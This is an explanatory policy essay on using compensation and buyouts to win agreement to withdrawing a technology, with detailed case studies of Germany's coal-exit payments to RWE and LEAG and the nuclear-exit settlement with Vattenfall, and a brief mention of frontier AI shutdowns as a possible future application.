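# Compensation and buyouts as a way to overcome opposition to withdrawing a technology

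## What compensation is meant to achieve when a technology is withdrawn

When a government ends the use of a technology or closes an industry, the people who own it, work in it or depend on it lose something, and governments often pay them. Compensation is a payment for that loss, whether made for legal or political reasons. A buyout is a narrower arrangement in which an owner accepts money to give up an asset, a licence or a right and leave the activity. Governments have used compensation or buyouts to end slavery, shrink fishing fleets, cut back tobacco growing and shut coal and nuclear plants. Such payments could also matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the computing equipment that trains and runs them. If a government ordered companies to switch these systems off within days or months because of a grave risk, the owners would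 stand to lose a great deal.

### Why a few losers can stop a reform

A reform whose gains far exceed its losses can still fail if the gains are spread thinly over many people and the losses fall heavily on a few. *Buy-in for Buyouts* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2023) gives the example of tax filing in the United States. If most Americans could file automatically, using information the tax agency already holds, the country would save an estimated $2 billion a year. The tax preparation industry spends over $30 million a year successfully lobbying against the change. Shared among well over a hundred million taxpayers, the saving is less than $20 each, so hardly anyone will campaign for it, whereas the industry would lose a line of business.

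In Germany, a "climate levy" proposed in March 2015 would have charged old and dirty power stations extra for their emissions, with the aim of closing plants that burn lignite, or brown coal. The industry resisted, and by July the government had replaced the levy with payments to operators who took lignite plants off the grid (Kriegler, Gulde and colleagues, 2020, *Phasing out fossil fuels*).

The economist Nicholas Kaldor set out the logic of such payments in 1939. If a reform creates more than it destroys, the winners can compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Economists call such a reform a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, whether or not the winners actually pay. But John Hicks wrote that past reforms carried out without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name".

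Trebilcock's *Dealing with Losers* (2014) treats money as one of several ways to soften a loss, alongside grandfathering (letting existing users carry on under the old rules) and phased or postponed implementation. A coal exit with a deadline two decades away compensates owners partly by giving them time, but an emergency withdrawal can't do that, so it has to rely more on money. Trebilcock also thinks political deadlock is overstated, since from the 1980s onwards many countries privatised, deregulated and tightened environmental and health rules, often over the opposition of concentrated interests.

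### Legal duty, fairness and consent

A government may pay compensation because it is legally obliged to. Closing a power station early can break long-term contracts and conflict with investor-protection rules, so *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes compensation as a "pay-to-break" mechanism. Some constitutions also require the state to pay for property it takes.

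A government may pay compensation because it seems fair. People invested money in plants or years in a trade in reliance on the old rules, sometimes with the state's encouragement. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, rejects a similar claim for people hurt by international trade, arguing that they are bearing a cost of taking part in a competitive economy and have lost nothing they were entitled to. That reasoning applies better to a factory that has lost its customers than to a lawful business that the state has decided to end, but it does weaken the case for compensating owners whose plants were already closing for market reasons.

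Compensation may instead be meant to buy the consent of someone who can block the withdrawal. The amount then depends on the recipient's power to obstruct and has little to do with what they deserve.

These grounds often support paying different people. A miner who has worked underground for twenty years may have a strong claim in fairness but no legal right to the job and little influence alone. The company that employs him may have a contract and a lobbyist but a weak moral case. A payment can also serve one purpose and not another. For example, a court award that arrives ten years after a closure meets the legal duty but comes too late to win agreement to the closure.

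Governments weigh the purposes of compensation differently. Bang and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing cost and justice concerns in the energy transition*, compared coal exits in Germany and the UK. The German government relied on help for the likely losers to make its policy legitimate, whereas the UK put cost-effectiveness first. Bang and colleagues expect British concern about fairness to grow when the country phases out gas, which involves more jobs and larger economic interests.

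### The bargain and how it fails

Suppose ending an activity would gain the public €100 million and lose its only owner €30 million. If the owner can block the exit and is offered nothing, they will block it, and the public will forgo €100 million so that the owner can keep €30 million. Any payment between those two amounts would leave both better off. A payment of €40 million would leave the owner €10 million ahead and the public €60 million ahead, and a payment of €90 million would reverse those gains. The joint gain is €70 million either way, but because the payment determines how it is divided, two sides that both want a deal can still fight hard over the terms.

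The minimum payment an owner will accept depends on what the owner expects to happen if talks fail. The floor of 30 assumes the owner is certain to be able to block the withdrawal. An owner who expects a 50% chance of losing the political fight, and no compensation after losing, faces an expected loss of 15 and should accept any payment above that. But if a court would award the full 30 after that loss, the owner has no reason to accept less.

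A government that does not know how much an owner would lose can offer too much or too little. Srivastav and Zaehringer note that owners of coal plants have an incentive to overstate the cost of closing, and in one-to-one talks owners can exploit the government's lack of information. Suppose an owner would lose 30 but claims 80. If the government believes the claim and pays it, the exit goes ahead, but 50 of the payment is overcompensation, meaning money above the loss the withdrawal causes. A government that discounts every claim may offer 40 to an owner who really would lose 60, and so miss a worthwhile exit.

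An auction can discourage owners from asking for too much, because they compete for a limited amount of closure money and may get none if their bids are too high. Auctions need enough rival bidders, though. Alberta, with three major private owners, negotiated instead and set aside a little over C$1 billion. Ontario had neither problem, because a public company owned all its remaining coal plants and wrote off their remaining value.

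Suppose the activity is divided among three owners who would each lose 10 by leaving, and the public gains 100 only if all three leave. Two sign for 15 each. The third can then ask for almost 100, because the government cannot recover the 30 it has already spent and the public gains nothing unless the third owner leaves too. If the government agrees, it will have paid nearly 130 for something worth 100. An owner who delays agreement to get more is called a holdout. Since every owner can see the advantage of signing last, nobody hurries to sign first. The government can protect itself by making each contract conditional on all the others, or by taking legal power to compel the last owner to leave at a set price.

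How much one owner's refusal to close matters depends on the technology. Each coal plant that closes cuts pollution whether or not others close, so an owner who refuses holds back only that plant's share of the benefit. If a single remaining operator could undo the benefit of everyone else's exit, that operator can demand a large payment.

Compensation has to be credible, because the owner usually closes first and collects later. If a government promises an owner 50 in instalments, and the owner sees an even chance that the next government will cancel before paying anything, the promise is worth 25, which does not cover a loss of 30. Such doubts have some basis. In survey experiments on buying out the US coal and tax preparation industries, Arel-Bundock and Pelc found that a majority of respondents did not oppose going back on the compensation once the reform had passed. The strongest supporters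 of reform were the most likely to favour doing so. Because the deals were hypothetical, these results are better evidence of how little voters might punish a broken promise than of how often governments break one. Paying everything up front would reassure the owner, but the owner could then take the money and return to the business by another route.

The government can also refuse a good deal, because the gains go to the public while the treasury has to find the money. A 1985 proposal in the US Senate would have replaced farm subsidies with transition payments that ended after six years. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $51 billion over the first three years, and Republicans rejected it as too expensive. According to Arel-Bundock and Pelc, the subsidies that stayed in place then cost $25.8 billion in their first year. Compensation is even harder for governments to fund in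 climate policy because, as Kriegler and colleagues observe, it falls due at once and mostly at home, while many of the benefits come later and partly abroad.

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found 43 countries with dated pledges to give up coal power and 24 with compensation policies, worth about $209 billion in total ($163–258 billion). Every country with a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had such a policy, while 20 countries with small fleets made pledges without one. This pattern fits the bargaining explanation but doesn't prove that payment is necessary. Five countries account for over 95% of the money, and the study counts pledges rather than closures. About half the total depends on international partnerships that had so far committed only $25 billion of the $107 billion attributed to them.

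### Four ways to measure the loss

Even an honest owner and a trusting government can disagree about what counts as the loss. A hypothetical coal plant, for example, cost €1 billion to build twenty years ago, and its owner writes that cost off evenly over forty years. The plant earns €60 million a year after running costs. The owner expects it to keep earning that for another twenty years, while potential buyers expect cheaper rivals to force it to close after five. Both discount future income at 8% a year. Closing the plant would cost €40 million in severance pay, €30 million for broken contracts and €50 million to clean up the site.

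| Basis of payment | What it measures | Amount for this plant |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | What a buyer would pay today | €240 million |
| Unrecovered cost | The part of the original investment not yet written off | €500 million |
| Forgone profit | What the owner would have earned without the withdrawal, in today's money | €590 million |
| Cost of closing | Severance, broken contracts and clean-up | €120 million |

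The largest figure is almost five times the smallest. Market value and forgone profit would be equal if the owner and buyers shared a forecast, so the €350 million gap between them comes entirely from different expectations about the future. The owner has an incentive to argue that the plant would have run for longer. Unrecovered cost does not depend on forecasts. If the plant would have closed in two years anyway, forgone profit would fall to about €107 million, while unrecovered cost would stay at €500 million. A government that paid the unrecovered cost would then be covering a loss that competition had already caused.

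Some of these amounts can be added together, but others overlap. Srivastav and Zaehringer count both the cost of closing and the forgone profit, which is reasonable where the government rather than the market forces the closure. Adding market value to forgone profit would pay the owner twice for the same earnings. Part of the closing cost would also have arisen anyway, since the owner would have had to clean up the site eventually.

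### Owners, workers, regions and users

All four measures start from the owner's accounts and, apart from severance pay, leave out what other people lose. Workers lose wages, and Alberta, for example, set up a fund to top up laid-off coal workers' income to 75% of their previous earnings. A region loses its tax base and customers, and governments have tended to respond with infrastructure and new employers. Users may face higher prices or lose a service, and a government can help them through tariffs or subsidies. *Transitional assistance policies for just, equitable and smooth low-carbon transitions* (Green and Gambhir, 2019) sorts such help by four strategies and five kinds of beneficiary.

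Outside the international partnerships, Nacke and colleagues trace about $66 billion in compensation to regional development, $23 billion to mining and power companies, and $6 billion to unemployment support and retraining. These amounts do not follow any obvious order of need. In an earlier comparison, *The cost of phasing out coal*, Nacke, Jewell and Cherp found that Finland mainly paid district-heating companies to replace coal, while Spain mainly paid regions and workers.

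Voters would probably rather compensate workers than companies. Arel-Bundock and Pelc found that buyouts win significantly more support when the money goes to workers. The Sierra Club, a US environmental organisation, also wants coal retirement schemes to put other stakeholders' interests before those of owners. But schemes that pay people to stop working often meet protests, as Pelc (2025) notes in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*. A wage may be only part of what a job means to the person who holds it. A government that has settled with the owner may also still face opposition from the town.

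### The objection to paying polluters

Many people think it is wrong to pay a company to stop doing harm. The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes damage should bear its cost. Kriegler and colleagues review surveys showing that the public favours this principle. Arel-Bundock and Pelc call the objection to paying such companies "moral aversion" and found that it outweighed other objections to buyouts, including moral hazard, the worry that payment encourages others to take the same risk or hold out for the same reward.

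When Germany's cabinet adopted its coal exit law, the climate economist Ottmar Edenhofer argued that a carbon price would have pushed coal out at far lower cost, and that operators had kept uneconomic plants running to collect compensation. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published his statement as *Shutting down German power stations could have been achieved more cheaply* (2020).

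Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, replied six months later in the University of Sussex's *To end King Coal's reign, must his loyal subjects get paid?* (2020). He conceded that paying billions to some of the world's biggest polluters "may sound unpalatable", but argued that compensating the biggest losers would help make the transition faster, easier to finance and more legitimate. In the article he was presenting, *The future of coal in a carbon-constrained climate*, Jakob, Steckel and colleagues (2020) are more guarded. They write only that strategies for overcoming vested interests "might include" payments to closing plants, and they name accelerated carbon pricing as a cheaper option to consider. Edenhofer is one of the co-authors, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

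Nacke and colleagues offer some support for Sovacool's side. Planned compensation averages about $37.50 per tonne of avoided carbon dioxide, well within the range of recent carbon prices in the European Union. But a carbon price raises public revenue while compensation spends it, so the effect on taxpayers is very different even when the figure per tonne is similar. The reply succeeds only if the cheaper route was politically unworkable. If a government could have imposed the exit and withstood the opposition, it didn't need to pay. E3G, a climate think tank, takes roughly this line in *How not to phase out coal*, accepting payments to operators only in exceptional circumstances and on economic evidence.

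An assessment of a past buyout needs to establish whom the government paid and whether those people could have stopped the exit. It also needs to establish how the government set the amount, since the method can conceal overcompensation, and who supplied the money, since taxpayers are usually as scattered as the people who gain from the exit. The speed of payment affects credibility, especially in an emergency. Finally, the assessment needs to cover whether the exit held after the money was paid.

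## Germany's coal exit and the dispute over overpayment

In June 2018 the German government appointed a Coal Commission, with members from politics, business and civil society, to find a way of ending coal power that most of the country could accept. In January 2019 it proposed closing the last plants by 2038. Germany's coal exit law of August 2020 adopted that date and capped remaining coal capacity at 30 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2022 and 17 GW by April 2030.

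Edenhofer and others thought that a carbon price would have phased out coal more cheaply. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023), Germany rejected that option because a national minimum price would have worked slowly if set too low, and if set too high could have shut many plants at once and endangered the electricity supply. The government also rejected closing plants without compensation because that would have interfered more with the owners' property rights.

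### Auctions for hard coal and contracts for lignite

The government planned yearly auctions from 2020 to 2026 in which owners of hard coal plants would bid for payments to close early. From 2027 at the latest, it could order the remaining plants to close without compensation. Owners of small lignite plants (up to 150 megawatts) could enter the same auctions.

An auction would have worked badly for the larger lignite plants. Two companies, RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, owned about 90% of the capacity, so there was little room for competition. Lignite also contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so the plants stand close to their mines. Closing a plant changes how much coal its mine must produce, and mining companies need years to change their plans. Hard coal plants can import fuel from as far away as Australia, so the order in which they close matters much less.

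The government therefore negotiated with the lignite companies directly. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, and parliament approved the contract in January 2021. The owners of three other large lignite units got nothing, because the law did not require those units to close earlier than the owners had already planned.

EU law restricts state aid (public money that favours particular firms), so the European Commission had to approve both payments before Germany could make them. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in March 2021.

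### Profits forecast for the 2050s

Germany justified the payments mainly as compensation for forgone profit. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the letter that opened the investigation, explains the method. Germany used a model of the European electricity system to forecast hourly power prices up to 2040. It used a second model to calculate when each lignite plant would run and what it would earn after fuel, carbon and fixed costs. It then added up the earnings each plant would lose between its closing date under the law and the date it would otherwise have closed, and discounted future sums at 7.5% a year to get their present value.

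| Present value, € billion | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed payment | 1.337 | 0.565 |
| Forgone profit, all plants | 1.525 | 1.291 |
| Forgone profit, leaving out plants due to close after 2030 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The payments are worth less than the amounts in the contract because the companies were to receive them in 15 annual instalments. Both payments looked justified only if a handful of plants would have stayed profitable for decades. Without the four RWE units due to close after 2030, the company's forgone profit was less than half its payment. RWE's plants would have had to run until 2051 for their lost profits to exceed what Germany had promised.

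Officials in Brussels doubted that the coal plants would have run as long as Germany's model assumed. The model gave them lifetimes of 48 to 70 years, whereas a study of mining costs that Germany also submitted assumed 40 to 55. Germany claimed 14 more years of profit for Niederaußem D, a unit that RWE opened in 1968 and closed at the end of 2020, but could not confirm that the unit met emission standards due to apply from August 2021.

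The long-term prices came from a 2018 International Energy Agency forecast, which put carbon at $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. European carbon prices already averaged €25 in 2020 and reached €53 in 2021. Higher carbon prices reduce profits from lignite more than from other fuels, so an outdated forecast could make old plants look much more profitable than they were. Germany gave the European Commission detailed figures for only two plants and did not show how the total would change under other assumptions.

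LEAG's forgone profit also depended on two mine extensions for which it did not yet have the necessary permits. Without the extensions, the figure fell to €0.371 billion, about a third less than the payment.

The European Commission also thought, provisionally, that German courts would have awarded less. German law gives owners no general right to keep operating until they have recovered their investment, and it does not protect expected profits as property. The German parliament's research service had concluded that the state could close older, written-off plants without compensation, and thought it would have to pay only owners facing an unreasonable burden. Yet the contract covered more than half of all lignite units, including many of the oldest.

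RWE replied that the closures violated its constitutional right to property and that the payment was less than its loss, so the money was damages, not state aid. Lexxion's commentary *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* argued that the Commission had given too little weight to the risk of losing in court. In the month the Commission opened its investigation, Germany had to agree to pay nuclear operators €2.4 billion after a constitutional ruling. A government can reasonably pay something to avoid a lawsuit it might lose, but for plants that had already paid for themselves, both the government's chance of losing and the likely award may have been small.

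### The case that Germany overpaid

Environmental groups and rival energy companies urged the European Commission to block or reduce the payments. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, argued that the sums were well above the companies' forgone profits. Other critics said most lignite plants were already losing money and would have closed early anyway. Like Edenhofer, they thought the prospect of compensation had given owners a reason to wait. They pointed out that some LEAG units would close a year later under the law than their previous owner, Vattenfall, had planned. They also complained that the law contained no formula, so nobody outside the talks could check how the government had arrived at the amounts.

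Figures that RWE gave the government support part of this argument. They show that 14 of its 16 units would have been fully written off by the closing dates in the 2020 law. The other two, Neurath F and G, opened in 2012 and would still have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030. If Germany had compensated RWE only for the unrecovered cost of its power plants, it would have paid less than a quarter of the €2.6 billion.

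Germany answered that the payments were fixed, so a company would lose nothing by closing a plant early and had no reason to delay. That is true of delays after the contract, but owners were also accused of having kept plants open beforehand to have something to sell. Germany also compared the deal with the payments that replaced the 2015 climate levy. Those payments cost €600 million per GW, against an average of €483 million per GW in the new contracts, but they also paid operators to keep their plants available as a reserve.

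The government had a stronger argument about RWE's mines. Mining companies must restore the land they dig up, and closing early can make that more expensive. Consultants put RWE's extra cost at €1.9–2.3 billion, mostly because saving the Hambach Forest meant redesigning a huge open pit next to it. This cost alone exceeded the payment's present value. The same study put the extra cost in LEAG's Lusatian mines at only €14–35 million. The European Commission accepted that such costs could justify compensation, but noted that the consultants had relied on public information and on closing dates that differed from those in the law.

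### How the energy crisis changed the calculation

The lignite business had changed a lot by the time the European Commission reached a decision on RWE. A plant that turns 40% of the energy in lignite into electricity emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so its carbon cost per megawatt-hour is close to the carbon price per tonne. The lignite for that megawatt-hour costs about €15.50, based on the mining costs that Germany later used. Subtracting both costs from the average power price gives a rough idea of how profitable lignite plants were.

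| € per megawatt-hour | Power price | Carbon cost | Mining cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30.5 | 25 | 15.5 | −10 |
| 2021 | 96.8 | 53 | 15.5 | 28 |
| 2022 | 235.4 | 81 | 15.5 | 139 |

These margins leave out the plant's fixed costs, and companies sell much of their power in advance at other prices, but the change is still very large. In 2020, when Germany and the companies were settling the payments, the critics' claim that lignite was losing money was plausible. Two years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, lignite was highly profitable even though the carbon price had tripled.

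In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation, which covered nine RWE units that had closed or would close by March 2025 and counted profits only up to the end of 2026. For units that had already closed, the consultants used futures prices (prices agreed in advance for later delivery) from the two weeks before each closure. For the rest, they used futures prices from late October and early November 2022. They estimated that eight of the units would have earned about €2.2 billion in present value. The payment, on a new schedule, was worth €1.7 billion, so Germany argued that it was justified. The European Commission approved the payment on 11 December 2023.

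The new method avoided the worst guesswork because it used actual market prices and looked only a few years ahead. But it justified the same €2.6 billion with different lost profits. In the first calculation, most of RWE's loss came from units closing after 2030. The second calculation left those units out and instead counted the profits that units closed early would have made during the energy crisis, which nobody negotiating the price in 2020 could have foreseen.

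Whether Germany overpaid RWE depends on the date from which one judges. The payment for its power plants looks too high compared with what RWE could reasonably have expected in 2020, though the mine costs may make up the difference. It looks modest compared with what those plants would have earned, but this second judgement also depends on the choice of prices. Three units still open in late 2022 accounted for €479 million of the forgone profit, and Germany declined to update their figures with 2023 prices, arguing that RWE could have locked in the autumn prices by selling its power in advance. Without those three units, the forgone profit falls to about €1.7 billion, almost exactly what Germany was paying.

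### RWE agrees to leave by 2030

In October 2022, while the investigation was still under way, RWE agreed to close its three newest units, with a combined capacity of about 3 GW, in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. Its compensation remained €2.6 billion.

These three units, RWE's newest, were among the four that had made its original forgone profit look large enough to justify its compensation. The four had accounted for about €0.9 billion of the €1.5 billion total. RWE was now giving up almost half of the three units' remaining operating time for no extra compensation. This suggests that it no longer expected much profit from burning lignite in the 2030s, as critics had said all along.

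In return, RWE could run two older units, Neurath D and E, for 15 months longer than planned, at a time of very high power prices. The government argued that this income would help offset the losses after 2030. Germany also agreed to pay the €2.6 billion in 10 instalments instead of 15, with the last due in 2029, which makes the sum worth about 11% more at the 7.5% discount rate used in the calculations.

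The government kept the right to decide, by 15 August 2026, whether to hold the three newest units in reserve until the end of 2033. These units might therefore stop supplying the market in 2030 without closing permanently. A fourth unit was already due to be on standby from 2030 to 2033, and RWE would receive a separate payment for this.

Closing German plants would not automatically cut Europe's emissions. Power stations in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and if German plants stopped buying allowances, companies elsewhere could use them. This is a form of leakage, in which an activity that someone has been paid to stop continues elsewhere. The coal exit law therefore requires Germany to cancel allowances equal to the extra reduction from the closures, minus any that the EU's own mechanism for surplus allowances already removes.

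### LEAG has to prove its losses

LEAG waited almost two more years for its money. After the RWE decision, Michael Kretschmer, premier of the eastern state of Saxony, complained that the federal government was doing too little for coal companies in the east. He demanded a quick solution for the €1.75 billion "promised to us" (Medienservice Sachsen, *Ministerpräsident Kretschmer fordert mehr Engagement vom Bund für ostdeutsche Braunkohlereviere*, 2023).

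The European Commission approved the compensation for LEAG on 18 November 2025, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU releases funds for coal phase-out* (2025). The €1.75 billion was now a maximum. The official announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, divides the compensation into two parts. One covers the fixed extra costs of the early exit, including support for employees, additional work on the mines and lost interest on money set aside for restoration. The other covers forgone profit, which will be calculated by a formula when the plants actually close. LEAG is due to close them in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038.

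The announcement gives no figure for either part. When the European Commission approved the plan in principle in June 2024, the German economy ministry estimated the fixed costs at around €1.2 billion and the conditional part at up to €550 million, according to Clean Energy Wire. Table.Media's *EU Commission makes Leag compensation partly conditional* (2024) reported that the fixed part consisted of €600 million for restoring mines and €600 million for LEAG's employees. The mine figure is far above the €14–35 million that consultants had estimated for Lusatia in 2020. The two figures may not cover quite the same costs, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

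The payment terms in the amended contract do not match the ministry's split either. The contract, published by the Bundestag as *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), gives LEAG five fixed instalments of €91.5 million each from 2025 to 2029, plus a refund for extra deposits it has already made. The refund is about €377 million, judging by the old payment schedule described in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025). The instalments and refund total about €834 million. On these terms, more than €900 million would depend on the formulas for lost profit, well above the ministry's €550 million.

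From 2029, LEAG must submit its figures every year to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, which will set the amount due. The regulator can demand documents, question staff and bring in outside experts. If LEAG qualifies for more than the annual limit, it can collect the difference in later years, until 2042 at the latest. The claims are worth hundreds of millions of euros, and the committee report puts the regulator's extra cost of checking them at about €0.6 million a year, plus €0.8 million at the start for expert advice.

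This arrangement protects taxpayers better than RWE's contract does. If lignite becomes unprofitable in the 2030s, LEAG will receive less, and if power prices soar again, the government will still pay no more than €1.75 billion. LEAG bears the risk and has to wait up to 17 years to learn how much it will receive. A company with more power to block the exit might have refused these terms.

### What the payments secured

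Germany's payments to the coal companies secured protection from lawsuits. RWE promised in its contract not to sue, and LEAG and its shareholders gave up their right to challenge the closures. When LEAG changed owners, the government made the amended contract conditional on a new waiver signed by the companies and individuals behind the new owner. Germany had told the European Commission that legal certainty was valuable in itself. The nuclear settlement had shown that an exit could be expensive when the courts were left to decide the terms.

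By December 2023, RWE had closed six power plant units on schedule, although Germany had not yet paid it any compensation. A promise of payment was evidently enough, but this promise was unusually secure because parliament had written the amount into law and both sides had signed a contract. RWE also had little choice by then, since the law fixed the closing dates.

It is harder to say what won over the coal regions. The Coal Commission agreed on an exit date and protections for coal workers before the government settled the companies' compensation in 2020, and regional aid came under a separate programme. The companies' billions in compensation can hardly have secured the original consensus on their own, though the commission did recommend negotiated closures for lignite.

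LEAG's compensation is hard to separate from Lusatia's interests. According to Table.Media, half of the company's fixed compensation is for its employees, to cover the gap between their current wages and a later pension or a lower-paid job. The rest goes towards restoring land that people will live beside for generations. LEAG's works council, an association of Lusatian municipalities and the state governments of Saxony and Brandenburg all submitted comments to the European Commission's investigation. These shared interests help explain why Kretschmer described a payment to a private company as money promised to "us".

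## Germany's nuclear exit and the Vattenfall settlement

In 2011 the German parliament ordered the country's nuclear reactors to close early and offered their owners no compensation. The owners and the government fought for almost ten years before the government agreed to pay €2.428 billion. In its later coal exit, Germany settled the terms with the owners before most of the plants closed.

### An exit agreed, postponed and brought forward

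In 2001 the government and the power companies agreed to end nuclear power, and parliament put the agreement into law in April 2002. The law gave each plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, and required it to close once the allowance was used up rather than on a fixed date. Owners could transfer allowances between plants, generally from older ones to newer ones. The allowances totalled about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), or some 262 years of output from an average reactor. The government wanted owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit, so the allowances were a kind of compensation in the form of operating time.

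RWE also received an allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich in return for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The plant had already closed for good, so RWE could use the allowance only by transferring it to other reactors.

The government that took office in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". On 28 October 2010, parliament voted to let the plants generate another 1,804 TWh, enough to run each for about 12 more years. Less than five months later, a tsunami struck Japan, and three reactor cores melted down at Fukushima. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered eight German units to shut for three months and then refused to let them restart. The industry report *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (World Nuclear News, 2016) criticised the government for acting without consultation or independent advice on the plants'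 safety.

A new law that took effect on 6 August 2011 cancelled the extra 1,804 TWh and set a closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022. It included no compensation.

### Why the closures were not an expropriation

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the nuclear exit was an expropriation, and they demanded large sums (Wehrmann, 2016, *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*). The label mattered because German law always requires compensation for expropriation, but usually not for new limits on how owners use their property.

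The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the expropriation claim in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). It limited expropriation to cases in which the state takes property from its owner and acquires it for itself or someone else. Closing a reactor may destroy its value, but nobody acquires the reactor. The judges reasoned that the state often removes things it has no wish to own because they burden the public, as when it confiscates the proceeds of crime. They also held that an operating licence is not property.

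Parliament still had to keep the burden on owners proportionate to the public benefit. If a limit on property would otherwise be too harsh, the state can sometimes make it lawful by compensating the owner. The judges therefore had to decide which of the companies' losses required compensation.

The court did not require compensation for the largest loss, the 1,804 TWh of extra generation that the extension had granted. This was almost twice what remained of the 2002 allowances when the extension took effect, but the companies had given up nothing to get it and had held it for only a few months. The companies objected that parliament had reversed itself without learning anything new about German reactors. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany, but they allowed parliament to respond to a change in public tolerance of risk because nuclear accidents, though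 very unlikely, can do enormous damage.

### The losses Germany had to make good

The 2002 allowances had much stronger protection. Parliament had granted them to make up for ending the owners' unlimited right to operate, and the government had promised that the plants could run undisturbed until they had used up their allowances. Under the new closing dates, two companies could no longer use all of theirs. Vattenfall stood to lose about 46 TWh, two-thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010, and RWE 36–42 TWh, about a fifth of what it had left.

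Their competitors, by contrast, had spare capacity. E.ON's reactors could run long enough to produce at least 35 TWh more than the company's allowances permitted, and those of EnBW, the fourth large operator, at least 9 TWh more. Vattenfall suffered mainly because the law closed Krümmel, a plant near Hamburg that it owned jointly with E.ON, after only 27 years, while every other plant got roughly the promised 32. The government could not justify this difference to the judges.

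Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce electricity equal to about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, out of the 262 years' worth that parliament had allowed in 2002. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that parliament could have prevented this shortfall by arranging the closing dates differently, without moving the final one. Most of the later compensation therefore came from an avoidable mistake in the timetable, which parliament had adopted within five months of the Fukushima accident.

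The judges also required compensation for investments that companies had made because of the 2010 extension and that became worthless when it was cancelled. They counted only investments made between parliament's vote on 28 October 2010 and the announcement of the shutdown on 16 March 2011. Before the vote, companies had invested at their own risk, and after the announcement they could no longer rely on the extension. RWE argued, for example, that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 and spent nothing more on upgrading it.

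The companies could not claim a specific sum in this court (Wilhelm and Grittmann, 2016). The judges gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law and let it choose the remedy. It could let some plants run longer, help owners sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms, or compensate the owners. Any payment had to be adequate but could be less than the full value of the loss. Meanwhile, the closing dates stayed in force.

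### A repair law that never took effect

Parliament passed its correction in July 2018, but the law would take effect only if the European Commission approved it under the state aid rules or gave binding confirmation that it did not need approval. Commission officials replied informally that they saw no need for an application. Germany's environment ministry treated this reply as binding and announced that the law was in force.

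Vattenfall went back to court and won in September 2020, when the judges ruled that the informal letter did not meet the condition and the law had therefore never taken effect. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law would have been inadequate anyway. Owners could claim compensation only if they had first tried to sell their leftover allowances on adequate terms, but they could not know in advance which terms they would have to accept. The only likely buyers were E.ON and EnBW, which could largely dictate the price, so Vattenfall would have had to accept a poor offer or risk getting nothing. Even then, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the companies would have learned exactly how much compensation they would get only in 2023.

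### How Vattenfall could also sue under a treaty

Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, so as a foreign investor it could claim compensation outside the German courts. Many governments have signed treaties promising to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. If a foreign company thinks a government has broken these promises, it can often take the dispute to a panel of arbitrators, usually three, without first going through the country's courts. The arbitrators decide whether they have the power to hear the case, then whether the government broke the treaty and, if so, how much it owes. They generally award money and cannot repeal the law that caused the loss.

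In May 2012 Vattenfall filed a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments. The case went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. RWE and E.ON, as German companies, could not use the treaty against their own government.

Vattenfall alleged unfair treatment and "indirect expropriation", in which a government destroys the value of an investment without taking ownership of it. German judges later rejected a similar argument under the constitution, but their ruling did not bind the arbitrators, so Vattenfall could still win on this point.

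Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, the case record published by the UN trade agency, UNCTAD. The Transnational Institute, which campaigns against investment treaties, gave an earlier figure of over €3.7 billion.

Germany argued that EU law does not allow a company from one member state to bring this kind of claim against another, but the arbitrators rejected that objection in August 2018. The case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany* also records two German attempts to disqualify the whole panel, which failed in 2019 and 2020. By early 2021 Germany had also lost twice in its own constitutional court, but the arbitrators had not yet decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

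### The settlement of March 2021

The government announced a deal with all four companies on 5 March 2021. The signed contract, published in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), gives the exact sums.

| € million | For unusable electricity allowances | For devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
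| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

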